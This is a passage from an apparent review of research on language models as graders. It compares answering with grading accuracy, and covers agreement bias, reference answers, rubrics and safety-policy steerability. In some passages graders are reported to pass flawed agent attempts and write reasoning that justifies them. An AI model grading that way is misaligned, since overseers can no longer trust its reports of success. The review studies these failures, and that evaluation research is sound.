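In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy in each role instead. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote responses for 13 language datasets, including dialogue, summaries and common-sense questions, and crowd workers judged whether the responses were correct. The models and crowd workers also tried to pick the correct response from a list. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one model did better than people at writing responses but worse than people at picking them.

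This finding compares models with people. The design can't show whether the models picked less accurately than they wrote, because the two scores measure different things. Many different written responses can be correct, but only one listed option counts as right. The picking score also depends on the wrong options. When GPT-4 had to choose a summary, it scored 100% if the wrong options were off topic and 19% if they were subtly wrong.

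Kim and colleagues (2024), in *The Generative AI Paradox in Evaluation*, used a task closer to ordinary grading. They gave three models 905 trivia questions, then had each model grade answers from the other two and from Vicuna-13B, a weaker open model. Each grader used a rubric it had written itself. GPT-3.5's accuracy was 0.79 when answering and 0.62 when grading. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.80, while that of PaLM-2, a Google model, rose from 0.66 to 0.70.

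Some of these grading scores are lower than a grader would get by giving every answer the same verdict. GPT-4 answered 88% of the questions correctly, so approving all its answers would have scored about 0.88, but GPT-3.5 scored 0.78 when grading them and PaLM-2 scored 0.79. Vicuna-13B answered 46% correctly, and GPT-3.5 graded its answers with an accuracy of 0.33, which is lower than it would have scored by either approving or rejecting them all.

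Oh and colleagues also checked whether models' grades were consistent with their own answers. GPT-4 failed to approve about 7.7% of its own correct answers, and GPT-3.5 about 18% of its own, mostly because it replied "I don't know". On questions they had got wrong themselves, GPT-4 approved another model's correct answer 78% of the time and PaLM-2 89%. Oh and colleagues regard this as grading without the relevant knowledge, but a model might also recognise an answer that it couldn't recall.

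The counts help separate the two explanations. PaLM-2 approved 262 of 313 wrong answers (84%) to questions it had answered correctly, so its approval of a right answer is little evidence that it recognized the answer as right. GPT-4 approved only 118 of 578 such answers (20%). Its 78% is better evidence of recognition, though it comes from just 45 answers.

*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had models answer each question several times so that both roles could be scored on the same scale. The answering score was the accuracy of an answer picked at random. The grading score was the accuracy of the answer the model chose as best from the same set, so the lowest and highest possible scores were the same for both roles. In 54 of 56 tests, the model's choice was not significantly better than a random pick. On trivia, LLaMA-2 70B scored 53.2% with random picks and 56.4% with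 its own choices, while the much smaller LLaMA-2 7B dropped from 37.1% to 20.2%.

Jiang and colleagues' test is fairer than the earlier ones, but it is less able to detect a real advantage. Choosing can only help when a set contains both right and wrong answers, so it can't help when a model gives the same answer every time. Failing to find a significant advantage also doesn't prove that none exists.

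### Fourteen models on three language tasks

Sieker and Zarrieß compared the roles on tasks from linguistics and the psychology of reasoning. The first task used German questions that presuppose a false political claim, which a good answer challenges. In the grading role, the model received the question, a response and an explicit statement of the false claim, and labeled the response as accepting the claim, rejecting it or being unclear. Human annotations were available for only three of the 14 models, so the task included just those three.

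The second task, also in German, concerned the choice between "the" and "a", or between "both" and "all". Speakers are expected to use the more specific word when the context supports it, which is why "a sun is shining" sounds odd. In an invented English example, a story mentions a basket with exactly one banana and continues "Anna takes XXXX banana". The model chose between "the" and "a" when answering, and labelled the completed sentence as appropriate or not when grading.

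The third task was deduction in English. Here is a made-up example: "If there is a white marble, there is a red marble. There is a white marble. Therefore, there is a XXXX marble." The answering model supplied a colour, and any colour that made the conclusion valid counted as correct. The grading model received a completed conclusion and replied True or False.

The table gives the accuracy of seven of the models on the last two tasks.

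| Model | Word choice, answers | Word choice, grades | Deduction, answers | Deduction, grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-14B | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

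On word choice, ten of the 14 models graded better than they answered, including Qwen-3-14B, by 0.56. Claude Sonnet 4.5 (by 0.18), GPT-5 (by 0.14) and two small open models answered better than they graded. On the false claims, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-8B graded better than they answered on both datasets. GPT-4o graded better on one dataset (0.63 for grading, 0.38 for answering) but not on the other (0.78 for grading, 0.84 for answering).

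On deduction, however, the grading scores are poor evidence that models judge better than they answer. Random guessing gets half of the True/False verdicts right, and no model except GPT-5 scored above 0.56. LLaMA-8B scored 0.51 for grades and 0.03 for answers, but it could have got the 0.51 by guessing, whereas a guess at the answer, which is a colour, is much less likely to be right. Similarly, Mistral-7B graded responses to one set of false claims with an accuracy of 0.33, which is what random choice among three labels would give.

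The reversal on word choice may have another cause. A model choosing between two given words can compare them, much as a pairwise grader does. The grading model sees only one sentence and must decide whether it is good enough. A model could prefer "the banana" and still consider "a banana" acceptable. That grade would count as an error, even though it doesn't contradict the model's answer. So GPT-5's perfect answers and weaker grades might mean only that comparing two words is easier than judging one.

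Unreadable outputs distort the comparison further. The scoring program could read only 5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's deduction grades because the rest broke the required format. The model's grading accuracy of 0.05 implies that all the readable grades were right and the unreadable ones counted as wrong. On word choice, Qwen-3-14B had a grading accuracy of 0.98 although only 81.8% of its grades were readable, so the unreadable ones must have been excluded. Only 65.9% of its answers were readable. If the unreadable answers counted as wrong, its accuracy on the readable ones was about 0.64, and the gap between its grading and answering accuracy shrinks from 0.56 to about 0.34.

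Finally, each grading task used a single prompt, and a different wording could plausibly erase or reverse a difference of 0.14 or 0.18 between roles. When Naik and colleagues tried three prompts for grading proofs, a strict step-by-step one lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%, largely because the model rejected more correct proofs.

### Do correct grades predict correct answers?

As a formula, the item-level difference that Sieker and Zarrieß calculated for each model and task is

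$$\Delta = P(\text{answers correctly} \mid \text{graded correctly}) - P(\text{answers correctly} \mid \text{graded wrongly})$$

A value near 1 means the model answers correctly almost only on items it also grades correctly. A negative value means it answers correctly more often on items it grades wrongly than on items it grades correctly. On deduction, Mistral-7B filled the gap correctly in 24.0% of the items it had graded correctly and 78.8% of those it had graded wrongly, which gives −0.55.

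Δ was usually negative on word choice. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that recognising a mistake may even interfere with producing the right word, but their breakdown by word suggests a simpler explanation. Most models tended to write "a" whatever the context, so they answered well when "a" was right and often at or below chance when "the" was right. They graded almost perfectly when "the" was right and sometimes less accurately when "a" was right. Their grading errors therefore fell on items they answered correctly by default, which makes Δ negative even if answering and grading don't interfere with each other. Some values are also based on very few items. Olmo-2-13B, another open model, has a Δ of −0.72, but it graded 99% of the items correctly, so its score for misgraded items comes from only a handful.

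High positive values also need careful interpretation. On deduction, Phi-4 (an open model from Microsoft) graded only 45% of the items correctly, yet it answered correctly on 100% of those items and 5.1% of the others. A grader that always replied "True" would be right whenever the conclusion followed. If those items also happened to have the easiest gaps to fill, Δ would be large even though the grader had judged nothing. Claude Sonnet 4.5's value of 0.60 on the same task is based on about nine readable grades.

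### Recall and recognition in newer models

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) ran a larger comparison covering models from early 2026. They asked the models for closing values of the S&P 500 share index, scores of NBA basketball games and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For each fact, they also asked the model to judge one true statement and one altered statement. Grade accuracy is the average accuracy on the two statements, so guessing gives 0.5.

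Every model scored higher at grading than at answering. Davidson and colleagues present the difference as a gap between generation and verification, but guessing could account for nearly all of it. If a model recognises exactly the facts it can recall and tosses a coin for the rest, its expected grade accuracy is a + (1 − a)/2, where a is its answer accuracy. The last column of this table applies that formula to the reported answer accuracies.

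| Model | Answer accuracy | Grade accuracy | Expected from recall plus guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 |

The match doesn't show that the models guess, since an average can combine real recognition on some facts with bad grading on others. On NBA games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted 80% of true scores and rejected 88% of false ones. Its grade accuracy of 0.84 is well above the 0.75 expected from recall and guessing. Across all three subjects, though, it showed agreement bias, a tendency to call answers correct more often than they are. It accepted 82% of true statements and rejected only 64% of false ones. More reasoning didn't help overall. When Davidson and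 colleagues raised the model's reasoning effort from low to medium, its answer accuracy stayed at 0.45, its acceptance of true statements rose to 90%, and its rejection of false ones fell to 61%.

Their training experiments give stronger evidence of recognition without recall. They invented 150 facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to judge statements about these facts before they could state the facts themselves, and grading accuracy could be well above chance while answering accuracy was near zero. Further training on unrelated facts damaged answering quickly and grading more slowly. So while a model is learning or forgetting a fact, it can pass through a stage in which it recognizes the correct answer but can't produce it.

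In the same experiments, Davidson and colleagues also replaced an invented fact with a new version and continued training. The models switched to the new answer, but when grading they approved both the new and the old one. The training text contained no statement that the old answer was now false. The researchers found a milder form of this mismatch in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 with the weekly Billboard song chart. When grading answers about which song held a given rank in a given week, the models were less likely to reject a song that had held that rank a week earlier or later than to reject a random song from that week's top ten.

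*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) gave graders the right answer, which most of these comparisons withhold. Eight models answered three essay questions in the style of the Thai bar exam, and examiners marked the essays without knowing that any candidates were models. The same eight then joined a panel of 26 models that graded 15 answers using the official marking rules and a reference answer. The three human examiners disagreed about answers that reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. Two gave such answers 6 to 8 marks out of 10, and the third gave them 1 or 2.

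Of the 26 models, 22 graded these answers much as the majority, two of the three examiners, did. Models that did well in the exam were no more likely to agree with the majority, and the weaker ones agreed with it more strongly. So a model given a reference answer could grade as most examiners did even if it couldn't write a good essay itself. But this evidence comes from three disputed answers, and agreeing with two of three examiners doesn't make a grade correct when the marking rules don't cover the case.

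## How the answer being graded sways the grade

A model grading an answer only has to accept or reject the finished answer in its prompt. It must find a fault to have a good reason to reject the answer, but it can accept the answer just because it didn't notice one. A grader that has less knowledge or checks less carefully will therefore tend to approve more answers, unless it is prompted to reject when in doubt.

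*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost couldn't be determined from them. A grader given only this reply found no error in three separate runs. When its prompt also included the passages, it flagged that one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar leniency in numerical scores, which cluster near the top of the scale because most answers look strong in isolation.

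Missing information isn't the only reason a grader passes a flawed answer. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) had models grade about 1,300 attempts by AI agents at tasks on websites and desktop computers. One agent had to buy the cheapest product with a certain attribute. It searched for the product, put the first result in the cart and stopped. The grader passed this attempt, although the agent had neither sorted by price nor checked out. The models could describe a good attempt, but when shown a flawed one, they often wrote reasoning that justified it. The researchers called this agreement bias. They suspect it comes partly from training on human ratings, which can teach a model to confuse what is true with what pleases people, but they didn't test this.

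### Measuring agreement bias

Let $q_1$ be the share of right answers that a grader accepts and $q_0$ the share of wrong answers that it rejects. If a fraction a of the answers are right, the fraction it approves is

$$p = a\,q_1 + (1-a)(1-q_0)$$

The grader's approval rate minus the model's accuracy, p − a, equals the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted minus the share that are right but rejected. The same grader can therefore overstate the accuracy of a weak model and understate that of a strong one, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out. Suppose a grader accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. It will approve 54% of the answers from a model that is right 40% of the time, but only 87% of those from a model that is right 95% of the time.

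Overall accuracy can hide the bias. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check model-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. Most graders accepted over 96% of the valid feedback and rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, a grader with those rates would be about 91% accurate, slightly worse than one that approved everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%). Combining the graders helped only a little. A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback, and a rule that rejected an item when at least four graders objected caught 30.9%.

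If the two rates are known from a sample that people have labelled, the equation can be solved for the true accuracy:

$$a = \frac{p-(1-q_0)}{q_1-(1-q_0)}$$

This works only if the rates are the same for every answerer. Jain and colleagues call that a strong assumption, although a related method brought their largest error down to 1.2%. The assumption fails badly in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 graded 4,530 answers from six systems built on the same small model. The questions were about solar-cell research, and many asked for statistics across published devices. Without an answer key, Opus accepted 6% to 11% of the wrong answers from systems that searched the text of articles, but 46.6% of those from a system that also queried a database. Some of the database errors were in the query, such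 as calculating a mean instead of a median, so they didn't show in the written answer.

The database system was right 52.6% of the time, and Opus approved 66.4% of its answers. Correcting the 66.4% with Opus's average error rates over all six systems gives about 95%, which is much further from the true 52.6%.

### Eleven graders and three answerers

A grader's success might depend mainly on whether it could answer the question itself or mainly on the answer it is grading. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these two influences in *Do Before You Judge*. They tested eleven graders from the Llama, Mistral, Gemini and Gemma families on 21 tasks of 100 questions each: 14 subjects from MMLU Pro (a hard multiple-choice test), three sets of school mathematics problems and four sets of conversations. Three mostly weaker models, Ministral 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, supplied the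 candidate answers. On the conversation tasks, the candidate answer was a verdict on which of two replies was better, so answering also involved some grading.

The graders also answered every question themselves. On MMLU Pro, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 88.8% when grading answers to questions it had answered correctly and 32.7% on the rest. (F1 combines the share of approved answers that are right with the share of right answers that the grader approves.) This gap does not by itself show that knowing the answer improved the grading, because a question that one model can answer is often an easy one that other models answer correctly too. A grader inclined to approve will score well on such questions whether or not it uses its own knowledge.

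In a hypothetical case with 200 questions, the grader accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 40% of wrong ones. Both rates are the same whether or not it can answer the question itself.

| | Right candidate answers | Of these, graded correctly | Wrong candidate answers | Of these, graded correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader can answer (120 questions) | 80 | 72 | 40 | 16 |
| Grader can't answer (80 questions) | 20 | 18 | 60 | 24 |

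The grader is right on 88 of the 120 questions it can answer (73%) and on 42 of the other 80 (53%). Its F1 scores on the two groups are 0.82 and 0.49. The whole difference comes from the larger share of correct candidate answers in the first group.

Lin and colleagues therefore split the real data into the same four groups, by whether the grader and the answerer had each been right. Graders generally did better when the candidate answer was right, whether or not they could answer the question themselves. On MMLU Pro, when the grader knew the answer and the candidate was wrong, F1 ranged from only 0.46 to 0.75. The paper's formula would give an F1 of zero for a group with no right answers, so these scores probably measure how well graders identified wrong answers. If so, the graders caught about 30% to 60% of the wrong answers to questions they could answer themselves.

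Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the weaker model, graded more accurately than Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU Pro questions that the grader had itself answered wrong and the answerer had answered right. All the answers in that group were correct, so the right grade was always an approval, and Flash Lite approved answers more readily.

Averaged over MMLU Pro, one mathematics set and one writing set, the share of answers that graders marked "Correct" exceeded the share that were actually correct by from 11.4 percentage points for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 21.8 for Mistral Large 2. These averages mostly reflect MMLU Pro, which supplied 1,400 of the 1,600 questions. The excess was 23 to 36 points on the writing set but only 1 to 7 on the mathematics set, where the answerers made few mistakes that a grader could wrongly accept. On the other five datasets, the average excess ranged from 4.7 to 16.4 points.

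### Holding the candidate answer fixed

To measure what remains of the link between answering and grading, Lin and colleagues used a partial correlation. For each question, let G be 1 if the grader answers correctly, J be 1 if its grade is correct, and A be 1 if the candidate answer is correct. Each is otherwise 0. The partial correlation removes the part of the link between G and J that A accounts for:

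$$r_{GJ\mid A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

In the 200-question case, the correlation between G and J is 0.214. The correlations of G with A (0.408) and J with A (0.524) also multiply to 0.214, so the numerator is zero, as it should be for a grader that doesn't use its own knowledge.

For the real graders, 25 of the 33 partial correlations on the three main datasets were below 0.3, and none exceeded 0.5. Lin and colleagues conclude that the ability to grade is largely independent of the ability to answer. That seems too strong, because the partial correlation can be low even when a grader's own knowledge makes a large practical difference. If the invented grader instead caught 28 of the 40 wrong answers to questions it can answer (70%) and 12 of the other 60 (20%), the partial correlation would be only 0.33.

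*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence for a stronger link. The researchers collected 1,200 model responses to mathematics, reasoning and finance questions and had analysts label them. In one test, graders chose between two responses, exactly one of which was correct, so a tendency to approve answers couldn't help them. The two strongest graders still agreed with the analysts much less on questions the graders couldn't answer themselves. The gap largely closed when the graders had a correct answer written by a person, which suggests that the main problem was missing knowledge rather than some other difficulty in grading those questions.

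### Answering before grading

Lin and colleagues' remedy, self-reference, gives the grader its own answer as a key:

1. The model answers the question without seeing the candidate answer.
2. The grading prompt presents this answer as the reference answer, next to the question and the candidate answer.
3. The model solves the question again, compares its result with both answers, explains its judgement and gives a verdict of "Correct" or "Incorrect".

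In the paper's example, Leo has 20 apples, gives away half, buys 12 and uses 5 in a pie. The model's own answer of 17 becomes the reference, and the candidate answer is 11.

The ordinary grading prompt for the multiple-choice and mathematics tasks already included an instruction to solve the question first, but the candidate answer was in the context and could influence the working. With self-reference, the model wrote its solution before it saw the candidate answer. On MMLU Pro questions that the grader could answer, F1 on wrong candidate answers rose from 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. The partial correlation between answering and grading rose by about 0.35 on average, and 22 of the 33 values now exceeded 0.5.

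A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better grades. A grader that only compared the candidate answer with its own would grade correctly whenever its own answer was right, so the correlation would be high by construction. In the 200-question case, this grader would be right on the 120 questions it can answer. On the questions it can't answer, it would wrongly reject all 20 right answers, and it would reject the 60 wrong ones only where its own wrong answer was different. It would therefore give between 120 and 180 correct grades, compared with 130 before.

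When the grader gets a question wrong, self-reference gives it a wrong answer key, and Lin and colleagues found that grading got worse on those questions. On MMLU Pro, self-reference improved the overall F1 only for graders that answered more than about half of the questions correctly. The method also penalises answerers for knowing something the grader doesn't. If a model checking its own work makes the same mistake both times, the method won't catch it, because the candidate answer will match the key.

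In Andrade and colleagues' method, the model commits only to a general description of what success would require before it sees an agent's attempt, and then grades the attempt against that description. GPT-4.1 Mini caught 65% of failed attempts this way, up from 40%, while its acceptance of successful ones fell from 96% to 92%. GPT-5 caught 87% of failed attempts, up from 78%.

### Reasoning before the verdict

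Lin and colleagues' graders approved too many answers even though they wrote out their reasoning before the verdict in every test. Andrade and colleagues compared several amounts of reasoning directly. "Built-in reasoning" in the table means the thinking mode of a model trained to reason at length before it replies.

| Method | Websites: failures caught | Websites: successes accepted | Desktop: failures caught | Desktop: successes accepted |
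|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict without reasoning | 44% | 91% | 60% | 97% |
| Reasoning on request | 47% | 90% | 63% | 97% |
| Built-in reasoning | 55% | 90% | 73% | 95% |
| Description of success first | 71% | 84% | 81% | 92% |
| Description first, with built-in reasoning | 70% | 86% | 86% | 91% |

When asked to reason, the grader caught only three more failures in every hundred. Built-in reasoning helped more, but on both sets of tasks it helped less than having the model describe what success would look like before it saw the attempt. This fits with the observation that graders use their reasoning to justify a flawed attempt once they have seen it. The benefit also varied between models. In a wider comparison, thinking raised the share of failures caught from 55% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 51% to 53% for Qwen3-235B.

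Other studies find that reasoning can make verdicts more consistent or robust. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a thinking mode raised the consistency of verdicts from 73.9 to 83.5 in a test of bias towards long answers. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that verdicts generally became less consistent when graders gave no explanation first, though a few of the strongest models held steady or improved on hard comparisons. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found reasoning models more robust on factual content but still prone to judging biases. These results don't show whether reasoning makes graders accept fewer wrong answers. It may not, since more reasoning made GPT-5.4 accept more false statements as well as more true ones.

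### Grading with a trusted reference answer

A correct reference answer can help a grader far more than extra reasoning can. Han and colleagues had graders work from the question and answer alone, with the material the answering system had retrieved, or with a computed answer key.

| Grader | Extra material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 11.1% | 30.7% |
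| | Retrieved material | 8.9% | 33.2% |
| | Answer key | 0.1% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 58.0% | 22.4% |
| | Retrieved material | 25.6% | 44.5% |
| | Answer key | 17.0% | 7.3% |

Without the key, Opus was more likely to reject a right answer than to accept a wrong one, so not every grader leans towards approval on every task. It approved 23.0% of the answers, close to the 20.4% that were right, but only because its two kinds of error nearly cancelled. Qwen3-8B showed the usual bias towards approval so strongly that it ranked first a system that answered from memory and was right 4.2% of the time. These questions are an extreme case, since a few retrieved passages can't confirm a statistic drawn from thousands of records.

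Krumdick and colleagues compared grading with no reference, with the grader's own answer as the reference, and with a trusted reference written by a person. On questions that Llama 3.3 70B had got wrong, its agreement with the analysts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.21, 0.34 and 0.72 respectively. On questions it had got right, the figures were 0.62, 0.54 and 0.74. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already observed that models given a reference could grade answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

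But the answer key has to be right. Krumdick and colleagues checked the reference answers that GPT-4 wrote for 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error.

Graders don't always follow the reference answer either. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with false ones and told 13 graders to mark answers against them. On school science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy at marking against the given reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, largely because it rejected answers that matched the false reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Asking GPT-4o to reason first increased its drop from 48.7 to 66.2 points, although reasoning helped when the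 replacements were plausible.

The drop nearly disappeared when the false reference was the grader's own wrong answer to the question. A grader may therefore depart from a wrong reference supplied by someone else but follow its own wrong answer almost as closely as a correct reference, which makes errors harder to catch when a model grades against its own answers.

Even a correct reference can mislead a grader if it is only one of many acceptable answers. Kumar and colleagues had graders look for errors in news summaries. Showing them the original article made their complaints more precise, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain.

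## How far the rubric and the scale change the grade

A rubric should replace the grader's own standard with a stated one. If it does, changing the criteria will change the grades of the answers affected, but rewording the same criteria won't change any grades. We can't tell from a count of changed verdicts whether a grader is responding to the criteria or just to their wording unless we also know which verdicts should have changed.

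### Grading with and without a rubric

The simplest way to test a rubric's effect is to remove it. *Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of scoring texts from eight datasets, which people had already rated on 34 criteria, such as fluency, surprise and logical correctness. The first used no grading prompt, only perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to a text's tokens on average. The other three prompted the model for a score from 1 to 5. One prompt mentioned quality in general, one named the criterion, and one gave a full rubric that defined the criterion and described each score. The table shows how well the scores correlated with the human ratings.

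| Model | Perplexity | Quality in general | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.289 | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Mistral | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |

GPT-4 Turbo graded as well with only the name of the criterion as with the full rubric, and Phi-3 graded better with only the name. The two smallest models gained more from the full rubric. The full rubric also helped more on two sets of short stories, where the correlation rose from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. For criteria about how well a text is written, perplexity, which comes from the answering role, correlated better with human ratings (0.51) than the model's prompted scores did (0.44).

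These results don't show that the models ignored the rubric. A correlation doesn't measure the overall level of the scores, so a rubric that lowered every score by one point would leave it unchanged while turning some passes into fails. And if a rubric describes the standard the model already uses, the grades should be the same with or without it. A better test would use a rubric that differs from the model's usual standard.

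### Changing the policy

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on safety grading in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. In safety grading, a model reads a user's request and a written policy, then labels the request safe or unsafe. They tested 13 graders, ten general models and three trained specially for safety. Their policy covered misinformation, self-harm, sexual content, child sexual exploitation, and violence and hate. Neutral information on most of these topics counted as low severity, and a request was unsafe only if it was high severity on at least one topic.

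They divide the grader's work into two steps, understanding the text and applying the policy:

$$z = h(x), \qquad \text{verdict} = f(x \mid s) = g(z, s)$$

Here x is the request, z is its topic and severity, and s is the policy. For the question "Where can I find resources on self-harm?", the topic is self-harm and the severity is low. The question is safe under the original policy but unsafe under a policy that forbids any mention of self-harm.

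Each step has its own flip rate. Context-sensitivity is the share of verdicts that change when the prompt adds an explanation $c_i$ of something in request $x_i$. Steerability is the share that change when a new policy s′ replaces s:

$$\text{Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i + c_i \mid s) \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

$$\text{Steer} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(x_i \mid s') \neq f(x_i \mid s)\}$$

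The term in braces is 1 if the verdict changes and 0 if it doesn't. Neither formula measures whether the new verdict is right, so Alloula and colleagues also compared the verdicts with human labels.

To test the first step, they collected 194 English requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, close to the end of many models' training data. One term was "Bombakhalas", which describes something crazy that is about to finish. Explaining the terms to the graders raised their F1 by 0.06 on average, or about 10%. The gain was 0.09 for GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, while Qwen3 did slightly worse. Explanations taken from other requests made little difference to accuracy.

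Explaining local terms didn't consistently help on 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, and over 70% of verdicts stayed the same. The models could probably already interpret most of these terms. In both datasets, verdicts changed more often on requests with rarer words. The low rate of change isn't a flaw, because an explanation doesn't alter the correct label, and a grader that could already interpret the request should give the same verdict.

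When the policy changed, the models changed too few of their verdicts. Dropping the original policy from the prompt changed accuracy by no more than 0.02, which suggests that the policy matched the standard the models had learned. Alloula and colleagues then wrote two policies that didn't match that standard. Policy A counted any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Policy B counted any mention of the five topics as unsafe, even neutral information. Under these policies, over 15% of verdicts on the multilingual requests should have changed, but on average only 5% did. Accuracy fell by up to 0.15.

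Comparing 5% with 15% may exaggerate how rigid the graders are. The 15% comes from human labels, and a grader that had already wrongly called a neutral request unsafe has no verdict to change under policy B. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence, because accuracy measures the final verdicts directly against the new labels.

The graders could follow an arbitrary rule when it had nothing to do with safety. When told to treat only mentions of ball sports as unsafe, most scored above 95% on texts about sports and other harmless subjects. Under the same policy, all the multilingual requests are safe because none mentions a sport. Most graders labelled them that way, but the Claude models, the small model Tiny Aya and Nvidia's safety grader got more than 15% wrong. The graders therefore seem to struggle mainly when a rule conflicts with what they learned about safety in training, rather than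 with new rules in general. Some of this resistance may be intentional, since a safety grader that any prompt could redefine would be easy to misuse.

Steerability also differed fairly consistently between models, with GPT-5.2 among the most steerable and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the least. Steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy under the original policy, so the grader that agrees best with human labels won't necessarily follow an unusual policy.

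### Replacing "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral labels

If the words "safe" and "unsafe" trigger a learned standard, neutral labels should make the graders easier to steer. Alloula and colleagues removed every mention of safety and asked the graders to sort the same texts into categories 1 and 2. The graders then changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to policies A and B, though still less often than they should have. The table gives balanced accuracy in per cent, averaged over graders. Sorry-Bench is a public set of replies to harmful requests, and the researchers wrote similar policy changes for it.

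| Texts graded | Policy A, safety labels | Policy A, neutral labels | Policy B, safety labels | Policy B, neutral labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual requests | 57.5 | 68.1 | 54.1 | 55.9 |
| Multilingual requests with replies | 68.9 | 69.3 | 68.4 | 49.4 |
| Requests with new terms | 62.5 | 64.3 | 63.4 | 62.9 |
| Requests with new terms, with replies | 66.8 | 69.0 | 62.1 | 69.4 |
| Sorry-Bench replies | 80.2 | 82.7 | 73.2 | 76.9 |

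Neutral labels improved accuracy in eight of the ten comparisons, but several gains were small. In one comparison accuracy dropped by 19 points, to about the level of guessing, so more changes of verdict don't always make the grades more accurate.

The two prompts differed in their instructions as well as their labels. The neutral prompt stated which content on each topic belonged in category 1 and which in category 2, while the safety prompt described levels of severity and left the grader to work out the verdict from them. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions. But the two prompts gave nearly the same accuracy on requests under the original policy, so the clearer instructions didn't help when the policy agreed with the models' training.

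### Reversing a criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, made a more drastic change by reversing the meaning of grading criteria from HealthBench, the medical benchmark. They sampled 1,000 conversations, with answers from Gemma 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Mistral-7B rewrote the criteria, and the researchers inspected the rewrites by hand. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then graded each answer under the original and the reversed criterion. Its verdict reversed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's.

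| Verdicts under the two criteria | Gemma's answers | Llama's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Met one and not the other | 168 | 322 |
| Met neither | 824 | 646 |
| Met both | 8 | 31 |

In most of the failures, the grader decided that the answer met neither criterion. Whether that is an error depends on how Mistral reversed the criterion. If the original is "The answer tells the user to call an ambulance", every answer meets either it or its exact negation, "The answer does not tell the user to call an ambulance". But the reversed criterion could also be "The answer tells the user not to call an ambulance". An answer that never mentions ambulances meets neither of these, so the grader would be right to fail it on both. Deciding that an answer meets both criteria would be a contradiction under either kind of reversal, and the grader did this in only 0.8% and 3.1% of cases. Bagaria and colleagues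 don't separate the two kinds, so the true error rates could be far below the 83.2% and 67.8% they report.

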